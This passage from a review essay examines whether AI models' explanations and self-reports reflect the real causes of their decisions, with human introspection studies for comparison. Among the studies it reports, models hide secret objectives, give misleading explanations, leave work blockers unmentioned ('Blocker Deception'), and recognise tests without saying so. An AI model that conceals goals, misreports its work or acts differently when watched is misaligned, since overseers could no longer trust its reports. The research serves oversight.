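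The phi-CCT has a weakness too, which is that it favours short explanations when few insertions change the answer. In that case, φ penalises unnecessary mentions much more than omissions. In the bad revision, for example, T − F stayed at 15 points, and φ fell mainly because the words that didn't matter outnumbered the others by 19 to 1. Siegel and colleagues saw this bias with Qwen 2.5 72B, which seemed more faithful when they asked for concise explanations than when they asked for comprehensive ones. The effect was strongest on ComVE, where only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer. That percentage depends mainly on which words the researchers choose to insert, so it shouldn't determine how faithful a model looks.

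They proposed a measure called F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations at five levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot T against F for each. The score is the area under the outer edge of those points. It is 0.5 if the words mentioned are unrelated to the words that mattered, and 1 if some level of detail perfectly separates the words that mattered from those that didn't. A model that only becomes wordier moves along the curve and gains little or nothing, while a model that gets better at choosing what to mention pushes the curve outwards. In the invented example, the first explanations and the bad revision each score 0.575 if plotted alone, and the good revision scores 0.67.

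### Was SR-NLE a real improvement?

Wang and Atanasova do not report the false positive rate, so their result could resemble either revision in the table. Their claim may still be correct.

Length may explain some of the improvement. The explanations grew longer with every round, despite the instruction to keep them about the same length, and unfaithfulness fell as they grew. In a smaller trial, Wang and Atanasova varied the number of words on the list from one to nine, and unfaithfulness fell as the list got longer. We'd expect this if the lists were identifying important words, but also if the model were just repeating more of the question. A list of every word in the input would come close to the cheating strategy.

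However, length alone can't explain the reductions in unfaithfulness. Self-criticism produced much longer explanations than the word lists did, but it reduced unfaithfulness by only 7 points, compared with 19 for attention. Which words the model added clearly affected the score too. They may have been the words that affected the answer, or just the kind of word that GPT-4o tends to insert.

A few controls would help to decide:

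- **Random word lists.** Give the model five words chosen at random from the input, and the same instruction to work them in. This could have a surprisingly large effect. If a question contains 20 different words, a random list will include the inserted one a quarter of the time. A model that used every listed word and dropped nothing would then reduce its unfaithfulness rate from 54.81% to about 41% without learning anything about its own reasoning.
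- **Equal length.** Compare the revised explanations with first explanations of the same length, for example by asking for longer explanations at the start.
- **The phi-CCT.** Revise the explanations for insertions that did not change the answer, and count how often they mention the inserted word. Doing this for every insertion would take about ten times as many explanations, but a sample would be enough.

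If attention-based lists beat random lists of the same length and φ increased, that would be strong evidence that revision had made the explanations more informative.

Even the better measures check only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, not how the explanation uses it. Siegel and colleagues note that an explanation could pass by calling the word irrelevant, or fail because it uses a synonym. The tests also miss words that gave the model a second sufficient reason for an answer it would have given anyway. And since every inserted word is an adjective or adverb, a model trained to score well could learn to mention mostly adjectives and adverbs.

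For these reasons, relying on a single measure would be risky. Sun trained models to do better on particular tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other tests. The same could be true of post-hoc explanations. Wang and Atanasova suggest adding tests of simulatability, which measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do.

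The choice of questions also limits what these results show. In their study of 75 models, Siegel and colleagues found that larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure. But they warn that a good model may solve common-sense problems much as a person would. It can then give a faithful explanation just by writing what people find plausible, without any insight into its own workings. Overseers care most about cases where people would object to the real reason, such as an applicant's religion. SR-NLE's tests on everyday common-sense questions are weak evidence of whether revision would reveal such reasons.

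### Reasoning written from a known answer

A model that revises its explanation already knows the answer it has to support. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how knowing the answer affects the reasoning a model writes for training data. Developers often have good answers to questions but no record of the reasoning, so they give a model the question and the answer and ask it to write the reasoning that connects them. The model writes this text from scratch and does not revise an earlier explanation.

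Peng and colleagues measured the influence of the answer in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the overlap between the reasoning and the distinctive words of the answer, leaving out words that were already in the question. Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the answer becomes to predict for a model that has read the reasoning. Some of that is desirable, since good reasoning should point to its conclusion. Trajectory anchoring is about the writing process. For a question Q, an answer A and reasoning made up of n word pieces r₁ to rₙ, it is

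(1/n) Σₜ [H(rₜ | Q, r₁…rₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | Q, A, r₁…rₜ₋₁)]

where H is the model's uncertainty about the next piece. A high value means that seeing the answer made the model much surer of what to write at each step.

They collected questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and used answers from Qwen3-Max. A smaller Qwen model then wrote the reasoning, and they analysed 5,000 examples for each set of instructions. Some prompts simply asked for reasoning, while others told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, in milder or stronger terms. Peng and colleagues also tried a method in which the model first writes an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5", and then writes the full reasoning from the outline. The table gives their rescaled scores, where lower means less influence from the answer:

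| Instructions | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Don't reveal it (stronger) | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the visible overlap, but made the writing process depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, just as people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking about it because they have to keep checking for it. This is a reasonable guess, but the scores show only that the dependence rose, not why.

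The outline reduced all three scores, even though the model had access to the answer throughout. When two other models judged 500 examples, both rated reasoning written from an outline as less driven by the answer than ordinary reasoning. The instruction to hide the answer helped slightly by GPT-5.4's ratings but did slight harm by Claude Opus 4.6's, so a reader may not be able to tell whether it helped.

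This is a reason to be careful about revising a post-hoc explanation to look less like a rationalization. If a bank asked its model to rewrite an explanation so that it didn't seem to start from the refusal, the wording might improve, but the explanation might depend on the refusal more than before.

However, we can't tell from this experiment whether any of the reasoning was faithful. One model produced the answers and another wrote the reasoning, so the second model had no decision process of its own to report. A text can also depend heavily on a known answer and still correctly describe how someone reached it, as a doctor's notes can when she dictates them after making a diagnosis.

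### Revising an explanation until it predicts well

In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) had a model revise its explanations and checked them against known outcomes. The system has three parts, each a language model with its own prompt. The first reads examples with known outcomes, such as whether a bank customer closed their account, and writes rules to explain them. The second uses the rules to predict outcomes. The third compares the wrong predictions with the correct outcomes and rewrites the rules. The cycle repeats until the predictions stop improving.

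In one experiment the system predicted whether people on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, would click on a live stream. Its initial rules were based partly on whether the person had an expensive phone, and its predictions were right 66.8% of the time. The first revision dropped the phone requirement and relied on how often the person had clicked in the past, which raised accuracy to 74.7%. Two more revisions brought it to 77.1%.

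Li also included the sort of control that SR-NLE lacks. When the system received irrelevant explanations of the same length as the real ones, its accuracy was 71.1% instead of 77.1%, so the content of the explanations mattered as well as the amount of text. With the bank customers, the full system was right 92.1% of the time, compared with 90.3% for predictions made without an explanation and 83.8% for a version that never revised its rules in response to errors. A poor explanation can evidently make predictions less accurate than having no explanation, at least when a model has to follow it.

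But the system's predictions depend on its rules, so they change whenever the rules do. This differs from rewriting an explanation while the decision stays the same. The system also gets fresh evidence in every round, because it sees the correct outcomes.

More importantly, Li uses "faithful" to mean close to the true relationship between the features and the outcome, but an overseer would want an explanation that is close to what the model did. Improving one can worsen the other. Suppose the bank's model refuses people because of their post code, but income actually predicts whether they repay. If an editor revised the explanation using repayment records, it would put less weight on post code and more on income. The explanation would become more accurate about who repays but less accurate about why the bank refused people.

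Combining explanations could make this worse. Li's system produces around 50 explanations from differently worded prompts and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of them. This is a sensible way to find general patterns in the data. But if only one model has learned an unusual rule, such as refusing people from a particular street, a majority vote among many models' explanations would probably leave that rule out.

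Researchers could adapt Li's method for oversight by replacing the correct outcomes with the model's own decisions. An editor would use the explanation to predict the bank model's decisions on new applications, compare the predictions with the actual decisions, and revise the explanation where they differ. The bank's model would have to stay fixed throughout, and the final check would need applications the editor had never seen. An irrelevant explanation of the same length would again be a good comparison.

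## Can a report produced separately from the answer say what caused it?

Suppose the bank trains its model with two scores. The first depends only on whether approved applicants repaid their loans. For the second, a grader scores only the accuracy of a report that the model writes after each decision on what led it to refuse or approve. If the post code decided a refusal, reporting that lowers neither score. A persuasive argument that low income was the reason wouldn't raise the first score, and it would lower the second because it would be inaccurate.

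In a separate reporting channel, a model gives an account of a decision apart from the decision itself, and developers often train the two separately. The argument for this is about incentives. When one score covers the whole response, a model can raise that score by making its answer look right, and the explanation is an obvious place to do that. Ferreira and colleagues saw something like this when their reward model scored answers and explanations together. OpenAI has tried the alternative by training models to write separate reports, which it calls confessions. A rewritten explanation could serve the same purpose if whoever rewrites it is rewarded only for accuracy.

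The argument depends on the grader being able to recognise an accurate report. A grader who can't check will give points to whatever sounds accurate, and the model will learn to write that. Suppose the post code decided a refusal, and a grader who has only the text accepts "post code" 40% of the time and "income" 90% of the time. Now let the grader check a random share c of the reports by rerunning the application, with one point for a true report and none for a false one. The expected scores are

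true report: c + 0.4(1 − c)

false report: 0.9(1 − c)

A true report earns more than a false one only if c is above one third. If the grader also takes away a point for every false report it catches, c only has to be above one fifth. So the grader can skip some reports, as long as the model can't tell which ones.

The two scores also have to stay separate. If the bank lowers the score for a decision whenever the report reveals a bad reason, the model again scores higher by leaving the reason out. This is hard to avoid completely, because people collect reports in order to act on them.

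A model can't report what it has no access to, however good its incentives are. So it matters how much models' explanations reveal about the models themselves, and whether an outsider could have written the same explanations.

### Predicting what the model will do next

A grader can test an explanation without looking inside the model by checking whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures this using another language model as the observer. The observer receives a question, the first model's answer, and a slightly different second question. It predicts how the first model will answer the second question, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is how much the explanation improves the observer's accuracy.

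An observer who is already right 95% of the time can't improve much, so they divide the gain by the largest gain possible. If A is the observer's accuracy, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

For example, if explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, and the NSG is 30%. A score of 100% means the explanations allow perfect prediction, 0% means they don't help, and a negative score means they make predictions worse. A model can't do well by repeating the question, as it can on the counterfactual test, because the observer already has it.

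Mayne and colleagues built 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, and whom a driverless car should hit. The second question in a pair usually described another real record from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features, such as the patient's age. This avoids the odd sentences that come from inserting random words. The study used 18 models from five families and five observers. The models sometimes gave their explanation before their answer, so not all of the explanations were post-hoc.

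Explanations from all 18 models raised the observers' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. This gives an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best models' explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always answer the same question the same way. To see how many, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an imaginary observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, that observer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, while real observers reached 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

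The average NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations either didn't improve predictions or made them worse.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened with roughly 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

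In one of the moral dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so a preference for saving women fits the two answers better than a principle of inaction. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Each model answered each question only once, so one pair of answers could be a coincidence, but an overseer who trusted the stated principle would have wrongly predicted the second answer.

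To test whether models are most misleading about characteristics they aren't supposed to use, Mayne and colleagues compared how often explanations were highly misleading when a given feature changed and when it stayed the same. On the income questions, changes in education and occupation raised the risk, while changes in race, sex and age made almost no difference. They concluded that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant information, and weren't hiding social bias. That's somewhat reassuring, but an average over many cases can miss a small effect like the one Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion. The models also had no obvious reason to mislead in this study, and Mayne and colleagues say it is an open question whether explanations stay as faithful when a model does have one.

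### Could an outsider have written the explanation?

An explanation might help an observer just by pointing out which facts usually matter. For example, anyone could mention that age is a risk factor for heart disease without knowing anything about the model. Wang and Atanasova assumed that models also have privileged access, or information about their own workings that an outsider can't get from their inputs and outputs.

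Mayne and colleagues tested for it by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family, and chose observers from outside both families so that no observer had a special affinity with either model. These were the average results:

| Family of the model that answered | NSG, its own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation | Lead in points |
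| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The leads come from unrounded figures, so three of them differ slightly from the subtraction.)

In every family, the models' own explanations helped observers more than explanations from other models did, even when those other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues emphasise this result, which is real evidence for privileged access. But the explanations from other models produced around nine tenths of the gain, so most of what an observer learned from a model's explanation could have come from another model given only the question and the answer.

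One possible source of the small lead is that most of these models write out some reasoning before they answer, and a model that can draw on that text has an advantage over an outsider that can't. This can't explain all of the lead, because the Gemma models don't reason this way and still led by 1.7 points.

A model might also do better at explaining its own decision because the same model produces both. When it has to explain why an applicant was a bad risk, it will tend to name the considerations that usually influence its judgments, and those are likely to have influenced the original decision. It can reconstruct its reasons this way without inspecting how it made the decision. For many purposes, an overseer shouldn't care whether the reasons were reconstructed or inspected. The difference matters when the real cause is something the model wouldn't identify as a reason, such as a sentence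 about religion, because a reconstruction will leave it out.

Researchers still disagree about privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, lists it among the field's core hypotheses. At least for decisions like these, the bank could have a second model write explanations nearly as useful as the first model's own. The second model would also be less likely to defend the refusal.

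### Training a model to report on itself

If models have only a little self-knowledge to begin with, training might give them more. The obvious method is to find out what influences a model's answers, then train the model to give explanations that correctly describe those influences. But training also changes the model, so it may learn to describe how it used to behave rather than how it behaves now.

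In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that this doesn't have to happen. They ran a model on each input twice, with and without a cue. In one task, the cue was a hint such as "Hint: A" in a multiple-choice question. They then trained the model to answer questions about the cue's effect. If the model chose A with the hint and B without it, the correct report was that removing the hint would change its answer to B.

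The training minimised the following loss, where M₀ is the original model and M is the model in training:

L(M) = E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))]

E stands for an average over the training examples. The first term falls as the model learns to assign a higher probability to the correct report e after the question q. The second term is the behavioural regularizer. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so this term grows as the model's ordinary answers y drift away from the original model's. The number λ sets how much the drift counts, and setting it to zero turns the regularizer off.

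The grader problem doesn't arise here, because the correct reports come from reruns. A plausible report that doesn't match the reruns counts as wrong.

Guo and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B on three tasks:

- **Hints.** The model answers multiple-choice questions, some with a suggested answer.
- **Moral judgements.** The model judges whether the writer of a Reddit post behaved badly. The cue is an instruction that affects whether the model treats the story as the user's own, since models tend to flatter their users.
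- **Refusals.** The model decides whether to comply with a request. The cue is a description of the user's role, such as a kindergarten teacher or a writer of fiction.

Without training, the model's reports were right only 14–18% of the time, even when the prompt included examples. After training, its reports on the hints task matched its behaviour about 88% of the time.

The regularizer reduced the drift in the model's answers but didn't eliminate it, so the original and trained models sometimes behaved differently. In those cases, the reports matched the trained model's behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though all the training examples described the original model. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

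Without the regularizer, the result reversed. The model's answers drifted much further, and its reports described the old model better than the new one. Developers who train a model only on explanations could therefore get fluent reports that describe the model as it was before training.

To test whether the trained model had just become easier to explain, the researchers trained another copy of the original Qwen on correct reports about the trained model. This copy got 78.5% of them right, which was worse than the trained model did on itself and no better than it did on its predecessor.

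They also looked for a link between the reports and the answers inside the model. A model's activations are the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes text. The researchers took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one but not the other. They copied activations from one question into the other, one position at a time, and measured how much this shifted the model's answer and how much it shifted the report. Across positions, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model without the regularizer. Some correlation is expected, since the model reads the same question to answer it and to report on it. The increase to 0.89 suggests that the trained model's reports depend on much of the same computation as its answers.

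Guo and colleagues think keeping the answers stable helps because the training reports have to stay roughly true of the model throughout training. To test this, they regenerated the reports at every step and made a chosen share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the training reports were right, and the model's own reports broke down when 60% or fewer were.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well. They trained Qwen on reports about Llama, although the correct reports for the two models agreed on only 53% of examples. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, but Qwen's reports still matched its own behaviour better than they matched the original Qwen's or Llama's. Errors in the training reports that reflect another model's behaviour may do less damage than random ones. The researchers also found other evidence against their hypothesis and say their account is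 incomplete.

The coupling also persisted after other kinds of training. In one test, the model learned answers to nonsense questions it had no prior knowledge of, without seeing any reports on them. It then correctly reported the effect of hints for 90.5% of those questions and 79.8% of new nonsense questions. In four further tests, the researchers mixed in ordinary training data that shifted the model's behaviour, and its reports shifted as well. A developer could use such reports to look for unwanted changes without writing new explanations each time.

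The main limitation for an overseer is that the question has to name the cue. A compliance officer would have to suspect the post code before asking such a model "Would your answer change without the post code?", and could then also rerun the application without it, which is more reliable. The trained report would be most useful where reruns are expensive or there are many possible cues to check, and the officer could confirm any worrying answers with a rerun.

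Each model also learned to report on only one kind of cue, and nobody knows yet whether training on hints would produce honest reports about post codes. The method needs a model whose behaviour varies. If a model refuses almost every harmful request whatever the user's role, the correct report is nearly always "no change", and the model can learn to give that report every time without learning anything about itself.

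### Getting a model to admit what it knows

A model may have the relevant information and still withhold it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) studied models with secret instructions and found that simple training in admitting mistakes made them far more forthcoming.

Their method, self-report fine-tuning, used only 770 short examples. The researchers wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both the first answer and the honest reply, so it learned to give some false answers and then admit they were false.

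They then gave the model long tasks of 20 to 150 turns. Each task gave it a legitimate job and a hidden objective, with strict instructions to keep the objective confidential. In one, it had to book travel for a group of visitors but choose only American Airlines flights, however expensive. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outsider. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had any hidden goals.

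The F1 score for detection combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, and a perfect score is 1. Ordinary GPT-4.1 denied having any hidden objectives and scored 0. After the training it scored 0.98, and it confessed to a nonexistent objective at most 1% of the time. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before. In three of the four tasks, this still worked when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story to use.

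Nothing in the training examples mentioned hidden objectives, so this is a surprisingly large transfer. Two variations help to explain it.

First, the training worked best when the false answers were the model's own. When Li and colleagues placed false answers in the conversation and trained the model only on the admissions, most of the benefit disappeared. Some of the benefit returned when they instructed the model to answer falsely, which made the mistakes more like its own.

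Second, the admissions had to match what the model believed. The researchers collected hard questions on which the model reliably gave the same wrong answer. Training it to correctly call that answer false mostly removed the transfer. Training it to call the answer true, which was incorrect but presumably what the model believed, restored much of the transfer.

A grader who knows all the facts can still train a model to report dishonestly, which complicates the incentive argument. If the model doesn't have the same information, it learns to write what the grader rewards instead of what it believes. To reward honest reports, the grader needs to know what information the model had access to, which is harder to check than a fact about the world.

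The experiment is weaker evidence about causes than about honesty. The model's instructions contained the hidden objective, and the score measured whether the model disclosed those instructions, regardless of whether it had carried them out. The model succeeded at the hidden objectives between 45% and 100% of the time. So the reports revealed what the model had been told to do, which an overseer with access to the instructions could have read directly. An objective that a model picked up in training might not appear in any text, and the model might not be able to describe it. Li and colleagues point out both problems.

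In a further test, an ordinary GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks, and the specially trained copy was then questioned about the records. The copy detected hidden objectives almost as well, although it recovered fewer details and a cover story easily misled it. It had made none of the decisions itself, so much of its success must have come from reading the records. This arrangement is useful in practice because the model that does the work never learns to give false answers, and its developers can train the copy purely to report.

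The model may also have confessed partly because the training made it less obedient to its developer. When a user contradicted the developer's instructions, the training reduced how often the model followed the developer from 72% to 61%, and one of the developer's instructions was to keep the objective secret. Li and colleagues think this contributed but probably wasn't the main cause. The training had no significant effect on how often the model completed its hidden objectives or escaped detection by an automated monitor.

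Newer models that behave better don't always report more fully either. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models it released in November 2026 took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention things that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

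Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. If an instruction is enough to make a model mention a missing file, the model probably already had the information but left it out. Such omissions are easy to fix because the developer knows what to ask for. But the overseer of a loan model would need to know that post codes might be a problem before writing an instruction to report them.

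### Reading the activations without asking the model

If overseers could translate a model's activations from numbers into words, they could read them directly instead of relying on the model's honesty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this, developed at Anthropic.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation from one point in a text and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to work out the original activation. If h is the activation, z is the text and R(z) is the reconstruction, then training minimises the average squared error

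L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The verbalizer earns more reward the closer the reconstruction gets, and the reconstructor learns to make better use of the text. The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

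This is a version of the incentive argument in which the grader is the reconstructor. It uses the text rather than judging whether it sounds plausible to a person, and its error shows how much the text helped. The verbalizer isn't rewarded for making the model's answer look good, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may therefore report honestly even when the model would be dishonest. The verbalizer also has access to information that an editor of a finished explanation lacks, so the data-processing limit on rewriting doesn't apply to it.

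But a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the text is true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did become garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a text. This kept the output readable, but the verbalizer therefore began by imitating plausible guesses.

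Researchers checked whether the verbalizer's text contained a private code by paraphrasing it, shuffling its points and translating it into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Experiments that edit the verbalizer's text provide the best evidence that it can identify a cause. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the verbalizer's text. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at a single point. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and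 a random change of the same kind had less effect.

Changing the activation and seeing the answer change is evidence that the information in it mattered. Finding a mention of the reward in the text is weaker evidence, because an activation can contain information that the model never uses, so even a correct description of it may not explain the answer. However, the model's choice of even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

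A similar edit worked less well with a poem. The verbalizer's text suggested that Claude was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text. Claude then switched its rhyme about half the time, sometimes with odd results.

Other cases show how an overseer might use the method to find a lead and then confirm it another way. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's text referred to Russian well before the reply, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples where somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

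In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491, without mentioning the conflict. The text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and had relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces which internal features affect the output, supported this. Someone reading only the reply would have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

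The method can also pick up suspicions that a model doesn't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. The verbalizer's text contained such signs in 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The signs generally became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so this pattern is the main reason to trust the measurement.

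The verbalizer's text is less informative when it shows no sign of a problem. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that the situation might be a test, but this suspicion appeared less often in the verbalizer's text than in the model's own words. The researchers had sampled only 50 points in each long response, but even at points right next to the model's remark, the verbalizer's text didn't reflect it.

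The most serious problem is that the verbalizer makes false claims about the input at a substantial rate, such as naming a Korean historical source that the input never mentions. Readers can easily check these claims against the input, but they can't easily check claims about what the model was planning or suspecting. There's no obvious reason to expect those claims to be more accurate.

More training improved reconstruction, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. On average, deleting a true claim from the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the reward favours the truth to some extent. But the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true. A false claim can still help the reconstructor if its theme is right. For example, naming the wrong Korean source still conveys that the text is about Korean history. The researchers therefore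 pay more attention to general themes than to details, and to claims that recur at several points in the text.

An overseer who wants to know whether a post code decided a refusal needs the kind of detail that the verbalizer gets wrong most often. If the verbalizer mentioned the applicant's neighbourhood at several points, the overseer would have a good reason to rerun the application with a different post code, but the mentions alone wouldn't show that the post code decided the refusal. The verbalizer also takes a lot of computation, because it writes around 500 word pieces for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every point in a transcript longer than about 10,000 word pieces. The bank might use it on a disputed refusal, but probably not on every application.

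## Do people report their real reasons once they have decided?

A human loan officer who refuses an application can usually give a reason when the bank asks. Psychologists have spent about fifty years testing whether reasons like this describe what produced the decision. They've found that people often miss real causes and name false ones, but also know more about some of their choices than an outsider could work out.

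### Causes that people don't mention

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe two experiments in which they tried to influence shoppers by changing the smell of some clothes. This didn't work, but they noticed that the position of the clothes affected people's choices. In one of the experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left.

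Nobody mentioned position when they explained their choice. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The pairs were identical, so the chosen pair can't have had a finer knit or weave.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named the first example they thought of in categories such as detergents. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students could still remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

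People also name causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the extract. But 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

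Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a response, not by looking inward. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may just be repeating a general theory of why people enjoy parties, after quickly checking that none of their enemies were there. Their explanation will be right when the real cause is obvious.

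This theory predicts that an outsider should do equally well. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file about a job applicant and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The women then said how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence them. The correlations were as follows:

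| Judgement | Women's reports and the actual effects | Women's reports and outsiders' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women described the influences on their judgements of intelligence very accurately, but so did the outsiders. For the other three qualities, the women's reports had little to do with what had influenced their judgements, and the outsiders made similar mistakes.

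### How strong is this evidence?

The results for the job applicant are less decisive than the table suggests. Each correlation compares averages for just five facts, and averages can't show whether any individual woman described her judgement correctly. Other psychologists objected to the statistics, reanalysed the data and found clear signs that the women had access to their own thinking.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, also criticised the use of outsiders, arguing that agreement between participants and outsiders is a confounded test of whether participants have access to their own thinking. If the real cause is obvious, for example, someone who remembers it and someone who guesses it will give the same answer. Shared mistakes are harder to explain this way.

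Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses themselves. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look foolish. The researchers had also chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. (They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.)

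*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a philosophical objection: critics of introspection have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper might know that they felt each pair of stockings and compared the weave, without knowing that the position of the pairs influenced the comparison. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help an overseer much. If an address made a loan officer read an application more harshly, an accurate description of the harsh reading would still leave out the effect of the address, which the overseer most needs to know about.

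### Defending a choice they didn't make

The stocking experiment shows that a group's explanations are wrong, but it can't show whose choices were affected by position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect when an individual gives false reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

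Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who later said they had suspected something raises the detection rate to at most 26%. The rate was about the same whether or not the two faces looked alike. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Some of the explanations can't have been true. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman might say they had chosen her for her dark hair. Other explanations gave the original reason even though it didn't fit the swapped picture. Someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had liked her smile. Independent raters compared explanations of real and swapped choices and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty, so an overseer who relied on how sincere an explanation sounded could not have told the two apart.

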